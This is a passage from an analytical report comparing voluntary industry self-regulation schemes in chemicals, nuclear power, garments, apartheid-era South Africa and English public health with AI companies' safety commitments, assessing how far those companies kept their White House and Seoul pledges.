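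The study's main weakness is that only 42 of its 2,950 companies were members. All 42 were large and American, so smaller members or those in other countries may have behaved differently. A company might also attract more scrutiny after joining, and so have more concerns recorded against it without behaving worse. Berliner and Prakash checked for this and found signs of extra scrutiny for strengths but not for concerns. Companies that joined because they expected a scandal would be harder to detect, though the researchers tried to allow for this by using companies' tendency to copy others in their sector.

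These results suggest caution in judging AI companies. Someone who counted only strengths, such as a new safety team, a published policy or a seat on a standards body, could conclude that a company was improving even though the risk from its models was growing.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, and all of them joined. Joseph Rees, who wrote the best-known study of INPO, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Several arrangements gave INPO power over its members that Responsible Care lacked.

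INPO sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch operators at work and know good practice from their own jobs. INPO then grades the plant, and the chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, where those with poor grades have to face the people whose companies they have put at risk.

The title of Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the risk those companies share. American law requires every reactor operator to contribute if an accident costs more than the responsible plant's own insurance covers. A serious accident at any plant could also turn the public against nuclear power as a whole.

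But sharing the cost of accidents does not by itself make companies careful. If 50 companies split the bill equally, each has a reason to watch the other 49, but a careless company pays only a fiftieth of the damage it causes. Insurance partly corrects this. The companies jointly own an insurer that requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant pays more even before an accident.

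The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down, backs up INPO's peer pressure. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO normally keeps its findings confidential, but King and Lenox report that it had twice shown an assessment to the commission, which then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Peer pressure alone was not always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the decisive step came in 1987, when the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

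The evidence that INPO worked is less rigorous than the evidence that Responsible Care did not. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s, but every company had joined at about the same time, so there were no non-members for comparison. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. INPO has also had failures. Neither it nor the commission noticed in time that acid was eating into the reactor's steel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. When workers discovered the damage in 2002, the hole was about the size of a football and only the thin inner lining was left at that spot.

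Some of INPO's advantages would be hard to reproduce in AI. King and Lenox note that few companies were involved and that regulation limited competition between them. A power company that helped another run its reactor safely did not lose customers to it. AI also has only a few leading companies, but they compete fiercely, and an engineer from one who inspected another could learn valuable secrets.

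### Garment factories in Bangladesh

The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors for Western buyers had visited factories in the building, but they had checked working conditions, not whether the structure was sound. Clothing companies responded with two rival schemes.

A group of mostly European brands, including H&M and the owner of Zara, signed the Bangladesh Accord on Fire and Building Safety with international trade unions. More than 200 companies eventually joined. Signing was voluntary, but the agreement was legally binding on companies that signed. Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published what they found. Brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs, and had to agree terms with their suppliers that made repairs affordable. Unions held half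 the votes on the governing committee and could take a brand to arbitration. They took two brands to arbitration in 2016, and both settled, one for more than $2 million.

Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. The Alliance also paid for inspections and cut off factories that did not cooperate. But the companies controlled it, and unions had no comparable power to enforce its promises.

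When the Alliance closed in 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of the required repairs, much more than critics had expected. The Bangladesh Accord, whose terms were binding, reported similar progress on the hazards found in its first inspections. Binding terms may still have made a difference, because many factories supplied members of both schemes and so had to satisfy the stricter one. The Alliance's members also knew that journalists and unions would compare them with the Accord's. No one knows how the Alliance would have behaved without a binding scheme alongside it.

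One experiment gives firmer evidence about part of the Alliance's work. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees with worker representatives, but many factories ignored it. The economist Laura Boudreau worked with the Alliance to randomly choose which of 84 factories buyers would pressure to comply. The factories put under pressure were more likely to obey the law and had somewhat better physical safety, with no detectable loss of jobs or wages. The comparison factories also belonged to the Alliance, so the experiment measured the effect of extra enforcement, not the whole scheme. But it shows that a company-run scheme can change behaviour when it checks a specific duty and its members can withdraw their orders.

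The brands were regulating their suppliers, whereas AI companies mostly promise to restrain themselves. A factory owner who loses Walmart's orders may go out of business. The closest equivalent in AI would be large customers or cloud providers that refused to deal with a developer until it fixed a safety problem.

### Environmental programmes as a whole

A 2008 meta-analysis of voluntary environmental programmes by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides found that participants did not improve more than non-participants on average, and that programmes in which companies monitored themselves did particularly badly. The analysis covered only the few programmes that researchers had already measured, and it had the same problems with adverse selection as the earlier studies.

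The average hides disagreement, even about single programmes. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme asked companies in the early 1990s to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. A literature review by Vidovic and colleagues cites several studies that found it reduced pollution and several that found no benefit. Results are also mixed for ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that requires outside audits. Two of the more careful American comparisons found that certified plants cut their pollution more than others, but a study of British sites found no improvement in regulatory compliance.

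ISO 14001 and the later version of Responsible Care both use auditors to check management systems, so the mixed results suggest that an audit alone is not enough. The published version of one paper on Responsible Care did not support the conclusion that members polluted less than non-members once monitoring began. Berliner and Prakash, who were more hopeful, had cited the unpublished 2013 version as evidence for that conclusion.

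### What the stronger programmes had that AI schemes lack

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. These outsiders have to be informed enough to find bad results and independent enough to report them. In an article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later added that effective programmes have a forum for revising their rules. *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, explains that penalties matter even if most companies are willing to behave well, because their willingness may depend on knowing that someone will force the remaining few to do the same. Otherwise, as Lenox (2004) argued in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, the whole industry bears much of the cost when one company fails to restrain itself.

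INPO and the Bangladesh Accord had most of these features. AI companies' schemes had some of them by October 2026:

| Feature | INPO or the Bangladesh Accord | AI schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled inspectors who examine the danger itself | Both | Partly: outside evaluators test some models, but companies usually decide what they see |
| Inspectors whom the inspected company does not choose | Both | Mostly absent: under the White House Accord, each company picks its own |
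| A common standard | Both | Mostly absent: companies set their own thresholds |
| A penalty for failure | Higher premiums or a shutdown for a nuclear plant; lost orders for a factory and arbitration for a brand | Partly: fines under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, but none in the voluntary texts |
| A direct cost to other companies when one fails | INPO, through shared liability | Only through reputation and the threat of regulation |
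| A forum for revising the rules | Both | Present, for example in the Frontier Model Forum |

The most important gap is that a failed inspection doesn't have to lead to a penalty. An evaluator who finds an AI company's safeguards inadequate can tell the company or, if the contract allows it, publish the result. No one then has to raise the company's insurance premium, cancel its orders or stop the release. SB 53 comes closest to requiring a penalty, but it holds a company only to its own framework.

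AI also lacks an equivalent of the Toxic Release Inventory. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required every large chemical plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner belonged to the programme. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. California and the EU now require reports of serious AI incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, but the reports go to governments, and incidents are too rare to show from year to year whether a company is becoming safer. To tell whether an AI commitment had done better than Responsible Care, researchers would need regular, comparable data from companies inside and outside a scheme, such as how often testers get past each model's safeguards.

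## What happened when outsiders stayed in, refused or walked out?

The studies of Responsible Care and the Global Compact measured what companies did after joining. They could not show what campaigners, professional bodies and experts achieved by supporting a scheme, refusing to support it or withdrawing their support. The evidence on that comes from individual cases, in which several things usually changed at once. Two cases are especially well documented: a code of conduct for American companies in South Africa, and a set of health pledges by English businesses. In both, some outsiders refused to take part, and those who did take part later walked out.

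### The Sullivan Principles

In 1972 nearly 300 American companies operated in South Africa. Apartheid law denied black people the vote, controlled where they could live and reserved many skilled jobs for whites. Anti-apartheid campaigners wanted the companies to leave because their taxes and products supported the government, however well they treated their staff.

Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, at first wanted General Motors to withdraw from South Africa. The company made him its first black director in 1971, and at his first shareholders' meeting he spoke in support of a bishop's proposal that it withdraw. The proposal won 1.29% of the votes. Sullivan changed his approach after a visit to South Africa in 1975, when American managers and a few moderate black leaders urged him to seek better treatment for workers instead. On 1 March 1977 he launched a code of conduct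 with twelve companies, including General Motors, Ford, IBM and Mobil.

Companies that signed the Sullivan Principles promised to desegregate canteens, toilets and workplaces, give equal pay for equal work, train and promote black staff, and improve their employees' lives outside work. They did not have to break any South African law. Seidman reports in *Monitoring Multinationals* (2003) that the first version left out recognition of trade unions, apparently because several important companies refused to allow it. Executives also hoped the code would ward off American laws against investing in South Africa.

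Critics argued that Sullivan had made it respectable for companies to stay in South Africa. In *One Step--in the Wrong Direction*, Schmidt (1982) reported on interviews there and found little support for the code among black trade unionists and church leaders. FOSATU, a trade union federation, had called the code "camouflage for employers". Desmond Tutu, then general secretary of the South African Council of Churches, told Schmidt, "We do not want apartheid to be made more comfortable."

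Schmidt also reviewed the signatories' own figures for 1981. Of the companies that responded, 95% had desegregated their facilities, but 97% of their managers were white. Nearly all said they supported their employees' right to join a union, but only two American companies, Ford and Kellogg, had signed contracts with African unions by 1980. The signatories also employed just 0.7% of the country's black, Asian and mixed-race workers, so even perfect compliance would have reached few of them.

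Sullivan's code helped companies keep their investors. When American students demanded that universities sell their shares in companies with South African operations, Harvard and others kept shares in companies that could show they were promoting reform, and the code was the only available measure of that. *The Slippery Sullivan Principles* (Multinational Monitor, 1985) reported on a survey of the fifty largest American companies. Most of those doing business in South Africa quickly pointed out that they had signed the code and earned high ratings. This largely fits the legitimation argument.

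But the investors also made the scheme more demanding. The companies had planned to publish one combined report on their progress, but investors needed a grade for each company to decide which shares to keep. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little began publishing these grades, and many multinationals tied their South African managers' bonuses to them.

The grades changed behaviour, though not always usefully. Arthur D. Little relied mostly on what the companies told it, and spending on community projects was the only item it judged entirely on verified data. Managers learned that donations counted heavily. By the mid-1980s they were competing to pay for classrooms and ambulances, while desegregation and promotion received less attention. Seidman found that nobody assessed whether the gifts did any good. The share of supervisory jobs held by black, Asian and mixed-race employees rose from 3%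 in 1977 to 16% in 1993, but there is no evidence that the gap between black and white average wages narrowed.

### Who made the code stricter?

Sullivan raised the requirements several times. A 1979 revision required companies to recognise and negotiate with registered trade unions, and in December 1984 the signatories agreed to lobby the South African government against apartheid. Seidman gives much of the credit to campaigners who never supported the code. They kept demanding complete withdrawal, so companies accepted stricter terms in order to stay. An executive at the drug company Upjohn, who had helped draft the 1984 clause, said that "the political atmosphere" had probably made it easier to adopt.

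South Africa's Wiehahn reforms may also explain the union clause. According to *Beyond Desegregation* (2020), the clause came four months after those reforms, which gave black workers access to the official system of labour relations. Sullivan's steering committee had earlier claimed that many of the changes then under consideration began with his principles. Each reform may have helped the other, but the timing makes it hard to give campaigners all the credit.

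Workers also used the code in ways its drafters had not planned. *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* (Webb, 2023), which draws on interviews with former workers and trade unionists, describes how workers used both sets of reforms as leverage at companies such as Ford and Colgate-Palmolive. They won little at first, but the experience and political skills they gained helped them later. A weak commitment was therefore of some use to people who didn't trust it.

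Stricter terms were unpopular with some companies' supporters. In *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Huber (1984) complained that the voluntary Sullivan code had become a "bureaucratic quagmire". The number of signatories peaked at 146 in 1982, according to *Stampeding toward the Exit*, and declined from the following year.

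### Sullivan's deadline

In May 1985 Sullivan gave the South African government two years to end apartheid. If it failed, he would call on all American companies to leave. He backed up the threat by approaching the companies' investors. By late 1986 he had commitments from managers of pension, school and other funds worth $50 billion, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sullivan Warns Withdrawal of U.S. Firms in S. Africa Could Snowball*. He planned to recommend that they sell their shares in any American company that stayed.

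On 3 June 1987, three days after the deadline, Sullivan told American companies to leave South Africa within nine months and asked the US government to impose an economic embargo. When a reporter asked whether his principles could continue without him, he replied that people had "kept the Ten Commandments without Moses". The signatories' council regretted his decision and promised to keep following the principles. One of its chairmen, Mobil's chief executive Allen Murray, said they would have to do so "without Sullivan" (Los Angeles Times, *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*).

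The Anti-Apartheid Movement's *The South African Disconnection* (1988) reports that 40 American companies sold all their South African investments in 1985, 50 in 1986, 54 in 1987 and eight in the first three months of 1988. Some of the early departures may have been made in anticipation of the deadline, but the pace rose only slightly in the year it fell due. In May 1988, two months after Sullivan's final date for leaving, 164 American companies were still in South Africa, according to a survey that the Los Angeles Times covered in *U.S. Leads List With 134 Companies Pulling Out*.

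Companies had other reasons to leave. The yearly return on foreign investment in South Africa had fallen from 15% in 1967 to almost nothing by 1984, and a popular uprising was spreading. Congress imposed sanctions in 1986, overriding President Reagan's veto, and in late 1987 removed a tax credit for companies operating there. Mobil stayed until 1989. Murray had been willing to carry on without Sullivan, but he blamed the withdrawal on the tax change, which he said had in effect raised the company's tax rate to 72% (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

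Sullivan's departure probably weakened the code more than it reduced the companies' presence in South Africa. The monitoring system lost momentum after he left, and only 50 signatories remained in 1993, though many of the others would have left even if he had stayed.

Leaving also had drawbacks, and it was often incomplete. *US pullouts hurt anti-apartheid groups*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that signatories had given $200 million to community projects since 1977 and that money from smaller companies had already dwindled. South African corporations bought about half of the subsidiaries that foreign companies sold. IBM computers and General Motors cars stayed on the market through the companies' former subsidiaries. The head of Arthur D. Little's monitoring office described one local manager who had raised his rating from the lowest grade to the highest. The next day, his American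 parent company announced that it had sold the business, and the new owners told him to stop the activities that had earned the grade.

Executives had hoped the code would prevent a strict law, but it did not. The 1986 sanctions act included Sullivan's principles, according to The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles*, much as California later wrote company frameworks into SB 53. But the act came nine years after the code, and nobody can tell whether Congress would have acted sooner without it.

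### The Public Health Responsibility Deal

In March 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies and other organisations in England signed pledges on alcohol, food, physical activity and health at work. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, thought partnership could achieve "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". He had developed the idea while in opposition, through a commission chaired by an executive of the food company Unilever, which also provided the commission with offices and staff.

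Six health bodies took part in the early discussions about alcohol but refused to sign. They included the British Medical Association, the Royal College of Physicians and the charity Alcohol Concern. *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* (Hawkins and McCambridge, 2019) reports that the six objected to the alcohol industry's conflicts of interest, the weakness of the proposed policies and uncertainty about what would happen if companies broke their promises. Many health campaigners wanted a legal minimum price for each unit of alcohol, which the industry opposed.

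The membership gave them reason to worry, as industry representatives later held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw the whole Deal and 11 of the 15 on its alcohol network. But other health bodies joined, including Cancer Research UK and the Faculty of Public Health, a professional body for public health specialists.

For a while, the health bodies in the alcohol network seemed able to have both a voluntary partnership with the industry and a minimum price law. In March 2012 the UK government promised a minimum price for alcohol, and on the same day the industry announced details of a pledge to remove a billion units of alcohol from the market each year. In the summer of 2013 the government dropped the minimum price for England. Cancer Research UK, the Faculty of Public Health and the other remaining independent health bodies then resigned, leaving only two health organisations in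 the network, both with financial ties to the industry. The remaining members kept meeting during 2014, hoping to win the others back, and the network closed with little publicity in 2015.

Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine evaluated the Deal. In one part of the work, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Getting England to be more physically active*, went through the plans and progress reports that signatories had published on their physical activity pledges, and judged how likely it was that the Deal had prompted each action. The team did the same for the other networks. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018), in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, brought the results together:

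| Network | Share of actions that the Deal probably or possibly prompted |
|---|---|
| Food | 26% |
| Physical activity | 15% |
| Alcohol | 11% |
| Health at work | 7% |

Most of the remaining actions appeared to be under way already. The researchers based these percentages on their judgement of what companies had written, and they had no good comparison group or record of conditions before the Deal. But participants gave similar accounts. One business interviewee said 99% of a long list of pledges would be "what people are doing, anyway".

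The pledges were also mild. Companies preferred to give customers information, which seldom changes what people eat or drink, and avoided the higher prices and limits on marketing that work better. They did not fully achieve even their two best-known alcohol pledges, on labelling and the billion units.

The six bodies' refusal applied to alcohol, but the shares for physical activity and health at work were about as low, so their absence is unlikely to be the main reason for the poor results. The health bodies that stayed until 2013 also achieved little. A determined negotiator might have won one or two stronger pledges by joining, but companies rarely volunteer to sell less, and the industry had most of the seats.

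Hawkins and McCambridge studied the Deal's political effects through 26 interviews with officials, politicians, campaigners and academics. They concluded that it helped keep policies the industry disliked off the agenda and gave companies more opportunities to meet officials. Health bodies had less access, particularly after they left. They did not interview anyone from the alcohol industry, which might have described events differently.

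The order of events only partly supports the view that the Deal displaced a law. The government promised a minimum alcohol price a year after launching the Deal, so the Deal had not yet convinced ministers that a law was unnecessary. Lobbying and disagreement within the government could explain why they changed their minds, though the Deal may have made the minimum price easier to drop by giving them an alternative to cite. The resignations left the alcohol network without independent support, but it might have closed in 2015 anyway, when the coalition government that created it left office. The resignations did not bring back the minimum price, which England still lacked in 2019. Scotland had passed its own law, which came into force in 2018 after six years of legal challenges by the industry.

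### Diamonds, surveillance and tobacco

The campaign group Global Witness helped expose how rebel armies in Africa paid for wars with diamonds. Its work contributed to the Kimberley Process, a scheme launched in 2003 in which governments certify that rough diamonds are not conflict diamonds, defined as those that finance rebels against legitimate governments. Industry and campaign groups take part as observers. In 2008 Zimbabwe's army killed about 200 people while seizing the Marange diamond fields, and in November 2011 the Kimberley Process allowed exports from Marange to resume. Global Witness, which had wanted the rules to cover abuses by governments, left the scheme the next month.

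Other campaign groups stayed, and the United States tried but failed to widen the definition when it chaired the scheme in 2012. The Kimberley Process makes decisions by consensus, so a few governments can block a change, and neither staying as observers nor leaving gave campaigners much power over them. Partnership Africa Canada, the other group most closely associated with the scheme's creation, stayed for another six years and then left with the definition unchanged.

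The Global Network Initiative began in 2008 as a partnership of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo promised to protect their users' privacy and freedom of expression from government demands, and to let independent assessors check how they did so. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, left in October 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the US National Security Agency's surveillance. Secrecy rules had prevented the companies from telling their partners about the government's demands, and EFF no longer felt able to endorse joint statements.

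Human Rights Watch and the Center for Democracy and Technology stayed in the initiative. In January 2014 the US government let companies publish rough figures for the secret orders they received, and in 2015 Congress limited the bulk collection of telephone records. Several large telecommunications companies joined the initiative in 2017. EFF's departure can't explain much of this, because Snowden's disclosures had made foreign customers suspicious of American technology companies, which gave those companies their own reason to go to court for more openness. EFF did stop lending its name to checks it believed the law had made unreliable, and that may have been reason enough to leave.

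Health bodies had more success when they refused to work with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The cigarette maker Philip Morris International announced in 2017 that it would give the foundation about $1 billion over twelve years for research on ending smoking. Within weeks the World Health Organization said it would not work with the foundation and urged governments and health organisations to do the same. In early 2018 the deans of 17 American and Canadian schools of public health said they would refuse the foundation's money.

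Philip Morris later cut its yearly payments, and in 2023 the foundation, which has since changed its name, accepted a last large grant and ended the arrangement. The refusals may have contributed to the cuts, because one likely benefit of the payments was credibility from respected scientists, and few had been willing to provide it. The company may also just have found better uses for its money. Unlike AI researchers, the health bodies were helped by an international treaty that already required governments to protect health policy from the tobacco industry, so each institution could expect the others to refuse too.

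### The Partnership on AI and the EU's expert group

Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It said it had learned from the other members but had not found that the partnership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society more systematically. It also wanted bans on some technologies, including facial recognition for mass surveillance, and saw less and less room for such positions in a body that depended on agreement with the companies selling those technologies.

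The partnership carried on with its other nonprofit members. In 2023 it published guidance on AI-generated media and on releasing powerful models safely, with contributions from OpenAI and other companies. Neither document was binding. The surge of public interest after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 explains them better than Access Now's resignation two years earlier. Access Now set no terms for returning, so the partnership had no specific demand to answer.

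The philosopher Thomas Metzinger publicly criticised the expert group that the European Commission had appointed to write ethics guidelines for AI, but did not leave it. By his count, only four of its 52 members were ethicists. On the day the guidelines appeared in April 2019, he called the process "ethics washing" in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, which means using ethical debate to delay or replace regulation. He and a colleague had spent months drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including autonomous weapons that kill and government systems that score citizens on their behaviour. Metzinger wrote that members close to industry wanted the phrase removed and that the group's chairman, a former president of Nokia, asked for this too. The published text referred to "critical concerns" instead.

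Metzinger still wrote in the same article that the guidelines were the best available anywhere. That made his criticism more credible, because he clearly did not want to dismiss all the group's work.

Two months later, the group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act prohibited social scoring by public authorities, and the final law's ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025. The Act does not cover military uses, so it lacks Metzinger's red line on weapons. His article may have embarrassed the group into firmer language, but Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation in July 2019 while seeking the Commission presidency, and many campaigners and members of the European Parliament also wanted bans. At the least, the weak guidelines did not prevent a law, and Metzinger, who had helped write them, could publicly call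 them weak and still see a ban on social scoring enacted.

### What can so few cases show?

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often leaving works. People remember them because a well-known person or organisation left publicly. There is no record when an academic quietly declines to join an advisory board, or when a company improves its policy after a member privately threatens to resign, which may be the most successful use of the threat. Outsiders usually leave in public only after private pressure has failed, so famous exits probably make leaving look less effective than it is.

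Many of the accounts also come from people who had taken a side. Schmidt and the Anti-Apartheid Movement campaigned for companies to leave South Africa, and Metzinger was describing a dispute he had lost.

A few cases can still disprove a general rule. Anti-apartheid campaigners helped make the Sullivan Principles stricter while refusing to endorse them, which contradicts the argument supporters of engagement sometimes make that outsiders must take part to influence a commitment. The Kimberley Process outlived the departure of both groups most closely linked to its creation, so a scheme doesn't always need respected names to survive, as critics sometimes argue it does. Weak voluntary schemes preceded binding law in the EU and in the case of South Africa, but in England a voluntary scheme went ahead without the promised law.

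The Sullivan case also suggests that people who engage and people who refuse can strengthen each other. Universities would have had no way to tell one company from another without Sullivan's code, and companies would have had little reason to care about their grades if campaigners hadn't been demanding that universities sell their shares in all of them. Both groups deserve credit, and a movement in which everyone had made the same choice might have achieved less.

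### Did a deadline or a joint exit matter more?

Only Sullivan set a public deadline. This had clear advantages over a sudden resignation, because it gave companies two years to prepare, let him recruit investors, and committed him to acting when the time came, which he did within three days. But the deadline was for ending apartheid, which only the South African government could do. The companies could lobby or leave, and many that left also had financial reasons. The withdrawal figures are compatible with a modest effect from the deadline but don't prove one.

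The evidence for acting together is somewhat better, and the clearest comparison is within the Responsibility Deal. Six health bodies refused together in 2011, but the alcohol network went ahead because other credible organisations took their places. When those organisations also left in 2013, no independent health body remained and the network never recovered. Whether any respected organisation remained mattered more than how many left. Global Witness, EFF and Access Now each left a scheme where similar groups stayed, and each scheme continued. Almost all outside groups refused to work with the tobacco foundation, and it struggled to find partners from the start.

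A joint exit may therefore be enough to discredit a scheme, but it does not produce a better one. England, for example, has no minimum price. In the two cases where stricter rules followed, a legislature was already willing to act.

| Scheme | What outsiders asked for | What they did | What changed afterwards | Likeliest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan Principles (1977) | Campaigners wanted companies to leave; Sullivan wanted fair employment, then an end to apartheid by May 1987 | Campaigners refused to endorse the code; Sullivan withdrew his support after his deadline | The code became stricter before he left and declined afterwards; many companies left South Africa | Falling profits, the uprising, sanctions and a tax change |
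| Public Health Responsibility Deal (2011) | Stronger measures, such as a minimum alcohol price, and clear enforcement | Six bodies refused in 2011; the other independent bodies left the alcohol network in 2013 | The network closed in 2015; England did not adopt a minimum price | The government that created the Deal left office |
| Kimberley Process (2003) | Rules covering abuses by governments | Global Witness left in 2011; others stayed | The definition of conflict diamonds did not change | Governments could veto reform |
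| Global Network Initiative (2008) | Honest checks on how companies handled surveillance | EFF left in 2013; others stayed | Companies could publish more about secret orders; membership grew | Snowden's disclosures and worried customers |
| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World (2017) | No tobacco industry involvement in health research | The World Health Organization and many others refused to take part | Philip Morris reduced its funding, which ended in 2023 | The company's commercial priorities changed |
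| Partnership on AI (2016) | More influence for civil society and room to support bans | Access Now left in 2020; others stayed | The partnership continued and published voluntary guidance | Public interest in AI after ChatGPT |
| EU expert group on AI (2018) | Red lines that AI developers and governments must not cross | Metzinger stayed and criticised the guidelines publicly | The group recommended a ban on mass scoring; the AI Act later banned social scoring | A new Commission president had promised legislation |

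## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

Outsiders deciding whether to support or leave a scheme need to know whether its members keep their word. The most thorough attempt to find out is Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. They took their thirty indicators word for word from the commitments and used what the companies had published by the end of 2024 as evidence. For example, they divided the commitment to protect model weights into three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and restricts access to staff whose jobs require it.

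Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 judgements in all, and gave a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on about 76% of the judgements, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording. For instance, companies had promised to protect children without saying how. The team gave credit for any constructive step, so Meta earned that point for working with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

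### The White House scores

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored much higher than those that signed in September.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All sixteen signatories | 53.3% |
| The seven that signed in July 2023 | 69.0% |
| The eight that signed in September 2023 | 44.6% |
| The six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74.4% |
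| The ten non-members | 40.7% |

Comparing Forum members with other companies is nearly the same as comparing July signatories with later ones, because the Forum's six members are the July signatories without Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, about the same as the weakest September signatories. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024. The gap in scores may therefore mostly reflect a difference between large frontier companies, which have staff to write safety documents, and everyone else, rather than an effect of joining the Forum or signing early. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study can't show whether signing changed what any of them did.

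Companies most often met the indicators that also helped them sell their products. All sixteen described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, but this was inflated because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

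Protection of model weights had the lowest average score, at 17% in the paper's summary and 22.9% in its results. The figures differ because Palantir has a score of zero in the text but full marks in the detailed table. On either figure, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero.

A score of zero does not prove that a company left its weights unprotected. OpenAI got no point for detecting insider threats, but it may have had a programme and not disclosed it, since a detailed description could help a thief. The companies had promised to secure the weights, but not to publish how. High scores can also mislead, because a company could earn a point by describing a precaution that it carried out badly.

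The commitment to publish reports on new models is different, because here the companies promised disclosure itself. A company that published no safety evaluations is much closer to having broken its word, though the commitments covered only models more powerful than earlier ones, and some companies may not have released any such models. Companies averaged 64% on public reporting.

In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the companies directly about their commitments and received answers from six of the first seven signatories. Its findings were similar. According to Wang and colleagues, it found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information and reporting to the public.

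### Did the Seoul signatories publish their frameworks?

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR's list of twelve published frameworks shows which companies had done so.

| When the company published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
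| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (a draft) |
| By December 2025 | Nvidia |
| Not on METR's list in December 2025 | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.ai |

Ten of the sixteen original signatories met the deadline, if xAI's draft counts. Several published their frameworks in the last few days before the summit, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs within the same fortnight, which suggests that the deadline made a difference.

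The six companies that missed the deadline faced no obvious penalty. IBM and Samsung could argue that they do not build frontier models, but Mistral and Zhipu present themselves as rivals to the leading developers. Mistral later signed the EU's code of practice, which requires a framework for the most capable models, so it may end up producing its promised framework to satisfy a regulator.

xAI's draft applied only to future models, and the company said it would publish a final version within three months. TechCrunch pointed out in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025) that the date had passed with nothing published. The final version appeared in August 2025, a month after xAI released Grok 4, its new flagship model.

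Publishing a framework is little evidence that the framework is good. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, or had a systematic way of finding dangers nobody had thought of. The study found the faults that Campos had described in 2023, which is unsurprising because he worked on it, but the low scores do show that companies had done little to correct them.

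The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies on their overall safety practices. *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up* (gcoleman86, 2026) reports that the institute's July 2026 index gave Anthropic a C plus, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek failing grades. xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments and DeepSeek had not, so signing did not guarantee a passing grade. The institute is an outside critic and could be expected to grade severely. gcoleman86 is wrong to describe the index as the industry grading itself.

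### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025, but did not publish a model card until about three weeks later. A model card describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google's was six pages long, and Wildeford told TechCrunch that it was so sparse that nobody could verify whether Google was keeping its public commitments (*Google's latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say*, 2025). Google published a fuller version at the end of April.

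That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, organised the letter. It cited the promises to be open about safety measures and to explain what part outsiders play in testing. Google replied, in TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025), that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It had also called the March release experimental and said full documentation would follow when the model became generally available.

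Google can reasonably argue that it kept to the wording of the Seoul text, which sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model and does not say whether an experimental release counts as deployment. But members of the public were using the model within days, and a safety report is most useful to them before they start. If companies can postpone their reports by calling a release experimental, the promise of transparency is much weaker than it seems.

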